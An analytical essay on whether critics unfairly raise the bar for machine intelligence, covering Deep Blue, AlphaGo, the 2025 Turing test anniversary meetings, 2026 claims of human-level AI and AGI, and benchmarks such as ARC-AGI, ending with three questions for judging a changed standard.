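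The objection is much older than the 1997 defeat, though it sounds like an excuse made up afterwards. Gonçalves reports that Turing was happy to use chess as a first test of machine intelligence until 1949, when his critics Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi dismissed it as rule-bound. No computer could yet play a full game, and anyone who agreed with them then had no need to change their mind in 1997. But Jefferson and Polanyi wanted machines to master human language instead, and Turing built his test around that demand. This history is awkward for sceptics today because the language standard came from Turing's critics.

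In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that a chess program able to beat anyone would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue's victory refuted the guess, since the program could not talk about anything, and the honest response was to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. By the time Kasparov wrote "The Chess Master and the Computer" for *The New York Review of Books*, a $50 program for a home computer could easily beat most grandmasters.

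A likelihood ratio, used earlier for deflections, makes this argument precise:

odds of "intelligent" after a pass = odds before × P(pass | intelligent) / P(pass | not intelligent)

Suppose an observer in 1979 thinks that a future machine has a 10 percent chance of being generally intelligent, and that an intelligent machine would have a 90 percent chance of becoming chess champion, but an unintelligent one only 1 percent. A win would then put the odds at 10 to 1 in favour of intelligence. But if the observer learns that fast search is enough to win, and raises the estimate for an unintelligent machine from 1 percent to 50 percent, the same win leaves the odds at 5 to 1 against. The observer has corrected a mistake about how hard chess is without intelligence, and has kept the same definition of intelligence.

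Raising the standard after a machine meets it is justified only if there is some reason, beyond its being a machine, to think it lacks general intelligence. In Deep Blue's case, the reason was that it could only play chess. Otherwise the argument is circular, because it assumes that machines are not intelligent in order to reject a test that a machine has passed.

Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, accuses critics of AlphaGo of something like this. Before the program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators said the game called for something close to artistic intuition, and computer scientists thought a machine's victory was at least ten years away. Afterwards, James Bridle put Go among a "narrow domain of puzzles", Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri stressed that its rules are fixed, and Kate Crawford called such play "statistical analysis at scale". Krašovec replies that these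 critics overlook the immense number of possible moves, which was why people had thought Go required a higher intelligence than following rules. He adds that one could equally describe Lee Sedol's play as billions of neurons firing, but that this description would not show that his play took no intelligence.

Both replies are good, but Krašovec quotes different people from before and after the match, and he does not show that Bridle or Crawford ever thought Go required creative intuition. The public standard can seem to change even when no individual has changed theirs, because people whose test a machine has just passed go quiet and people who never believed in that test speak up. Krašovec's examples therefore support a claim about public debate better than one about anyone's consistency. AlphaGo was also as narrow as Deep Blue, so the argument based on Deep Blue's inability to do anything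 but play chess applies to AlphaGo too.

### The anniversary meetings

The London meeting took place on 2 October 2025 at the Royal Society, where Warwick and Shah had held their 2014 contest. The Royal Society's *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025) announced panels on what Turing meant, whether the test is still relevant and what a future test should look like. Ball's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* gives the speakers' verdict on the test as "pretty meaningless, and always was", and Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports that the participants agreed to retire it.

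The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who hosted the meeting, argued that Turing had overestimated people, who are incredibly easy to fool. The philosopher Peter Millican agreed that ELIZA had somewhat undermined the test by showing how easy deception is. This objection doesn't fit the San Diego experiment, where judges caught ELIZA in 77 percent of games. Unlike the people who confided in ELIZA in the 1960s, these judges were trying to tell it from a real person in a second window. If judges were as gullible as Hall suggested, ELIZA should have done much better.

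Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, called the test irrelevant because language models are "just sequence prediction machines". Turing described this reaction in 1948, in which someone who knows how a machine works sees no intelligence in it. To complete the argument, Dillon would need to show that predicting sequences, however well a system does it, cannot amount to thinking. She also made a more cautious point that is harder to answer. She said that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations, which is compatible with accepting that the machine passed.

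The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus conceded that language models "pretty arguably" pass the Turing test. He considered this dangerous because people tell chatbots their most private details and treat them as friends, and he called the current chatbot mania an echo of the ELIZA effect. Krašovec thinks the ELIZA effect was common when programs were weak and is rare now that they are strong. Marcus's examples suggest that the ELIZA effect and the AI effect are common at the same time, perhaps in different people.

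Two weeks later, King's College, Cambridge, where Turing had been a student and a Fellow, hosted a conference called "The Next Turing Tests". *Imitation and Intelligence* (Forward, 2025) reports that James Manyika of Google said in a keynote, "We've passed the Turing test, now what?" The psychologist Alison Gopnik denied that general intelligence exists. In her view there are only trade-offs between abilities, and current AI is good at reaching a set goal but lacks the curiosity and play through which children learn.

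Tom Griffiths of Princeton suggested telling people from machines by testing for human limitations. For example, people are slow to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells out a different colour. A company already uses such quirks to identify humans online. This may work well for catching bots, but it does not measure intelligence, because these limitations are not signs of intelligence.

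Forward proposed a test in which an AI acts as the judge and has to realise that both hidden parties are machines. He would be willing to recognise artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, in a system that passed. But the Reading organisers gave human judges a similar test in 2008, when they included pairs of machines without telling them. A judge who was fooled would still have counted as generally intelligent.

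Some proposals abandon the comparison with people. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge AI centre, summarises an article in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo, Griffiths and five colleagues. They want evaluators to ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit its role, whether working with it empowers people, and whether its use benefits society. These are sensible questions about a product, but they don't raise or lower the standard for intelligence, because a system could do well on all of them without being very intelligent.

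By contrast, Chace (2025) keeps the test, arguing in *A test for consciousness, not intelligence* that it will soon matter more than ever as a test of whether machines are conscious. A pass would then mean more than it did before, although the judges and the conversations would be the same.

### Human-level AI in 2026

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argued that the conclusion is straightforward once people make fair comparisons and avoid judging everything by human peculiarities. Their evidence included GPT-4.5's 73 percent result in the San Diego experiment. They also argued against moving standards in general, on the grounds that a hypothesis that is revised after each new success to predict failure just beyond it is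 a dogma, not a scientific theory.

They applied the demand for fair comparison to bodies too. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they pointed out that severe physical limitations do not make a person less intelligent, so a machine should not need to move about either. This is a good argument against requiring motor skills, but a weaker one against the broader view that intelligence needs a body, because a person who can't move still has a body and years of seeing and feeling to draw on. Pothos and Widdows (2025) hold a version of that broader view in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*. They accept that chatbots satisfy most traditional notions of intelligence, but think chatbots still fall short because they lack a body and, apparently, awareness.

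Shortly after the London meeting, Marcus had written in *The Grand AGI Delusion* that "We aren't close to AGI". *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* itself cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 percent of leading researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That forecast was about one method, so it does not directly contradict Chen and colleagues. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to their article, concludes that AI may have human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another. This is plausible, since the two sides often agree about what the systems can do but disagree about what counts as human-level intelligence.

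People can also lower the standard when a term is vague. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* objects that companies can redefine AGI as whatever their newest model does well, a reversal of Tesler's slogan that is just as hard to refute.

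### Three questions for a changed standard

A changed standard may be a correction or an excuse, whether it moves up or down. Three questions help to tell which:

- Was the standard fixed before the result? If not, whoever sets it can choose one that gives the answer they want. Huang and Brockman's claims fail here because they fixed no standard at all.
- Can critics show the flaw without pointing to who passed? A good objection to a test would still hold if the machine had failed it.
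- Would humans be held to the new standard? If most people would fail it, it cannot be a requirement for human-level intelligence, though it may still be a useful measure of something else.

Rejecting the 2014 claim corrected a flawed pass mark and did not raise the standard. The organisers announced their 30 percent mark before the contest, but their critics' standard was older, since Shieber had published his objection to using Turing's forecast as a pass mark ten years earlier. The scoring rule was flawed whatever program was entered, because one that never replied could have passed. The parity standard is also fair to humans, because a machine has only to do as well as the person it is compared with.

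Whether critics unfairly raised the standard for chess depends on their reason for dismissing Deep Blue. The objection that chess is too narrow dates from before the machines, and Deep Blue's inability to do anything else confirmed it. The objection that Deep Blue did not use real thinking or intuition is weaker, because nobody inspects a person's mental processes before calling them a clever player. People still take good chess as a sign of intelligence in a person, but this need not be a double standard, since a human player has many other abilities, while IBM built Deep Blue only for chess.

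Jones and Bergen registered the parity standard before collecting their data, and two models met it. Anyone who rejected Eugene in 2014 for falling short of parity should accept that result or point to another condition they had already stated, such as Shieber's "appropriately lengthy" questioning. Critics who never trusted the test can still dismiss it. Block argued against judging by behaviour alone in 1981, and Gonçalves notes that Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford gave a talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful" in 1995. The weakest position is that of people who cited machines' failures as evidence, then called the test meaningless once machines passed.

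Judges in the 2025 test mostly made small talk and relied on writing style, and they overlooked clues that simple software could find. These are real flaws regardless of who passed. A separate complaint is that language models make things up. At the London meeting, speakers mentioned lawyers who had filed briefs containing invented material, which is a serious problem in a legal tool. But people also misremember and invent, and Kabbach argues that Turing's test was aimed at ordinary, error-prone intelligence from the start. A critic who cites such errors as evidence that a machine lacks human-level intelligence would have to compare its error rate with people's.

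Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare AI models, keep getting harder, often because models score too high on the old ones for those tests to distinguish between them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors, introduces an exam at the frontier of human knowledge because models already scored above 90 percent on popular older tests. Hardly any single person could pass this exam, so it would be a poor definition of human-level intelligence, but it works for comparing models.

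The ARC-AGI series is closer to Turing's idea, because its makers choose puzzles that people can solve. In its third version, a model has to explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By September, according to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

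The puzzles predate these results and people can solve them, so the series does well on two of the questions. Replacing a beaten version with a harder one is not goalpost moving as long as the old scores stand. It would be goalpost moving if someone had promised that beating one version would prove general intelligence and then asked for the next. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) raise a separate concern that applies whoever wins. They doubt that ARC's benefits outweigh the risk of goal substitution, since it encourages a race for top scores.

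Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in an adapted one, so sceptics and enthusiasts can each quote the score that suits them. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, as AGI Society explains. People also remember their reasoning while solving a puzzle, so the adapted score is arguably the fairer one to compare with theirs. The standard setup is better for comparing models with each other because it treats every company's models alike. Anyone who quotes only one score should say which comparison they are making.
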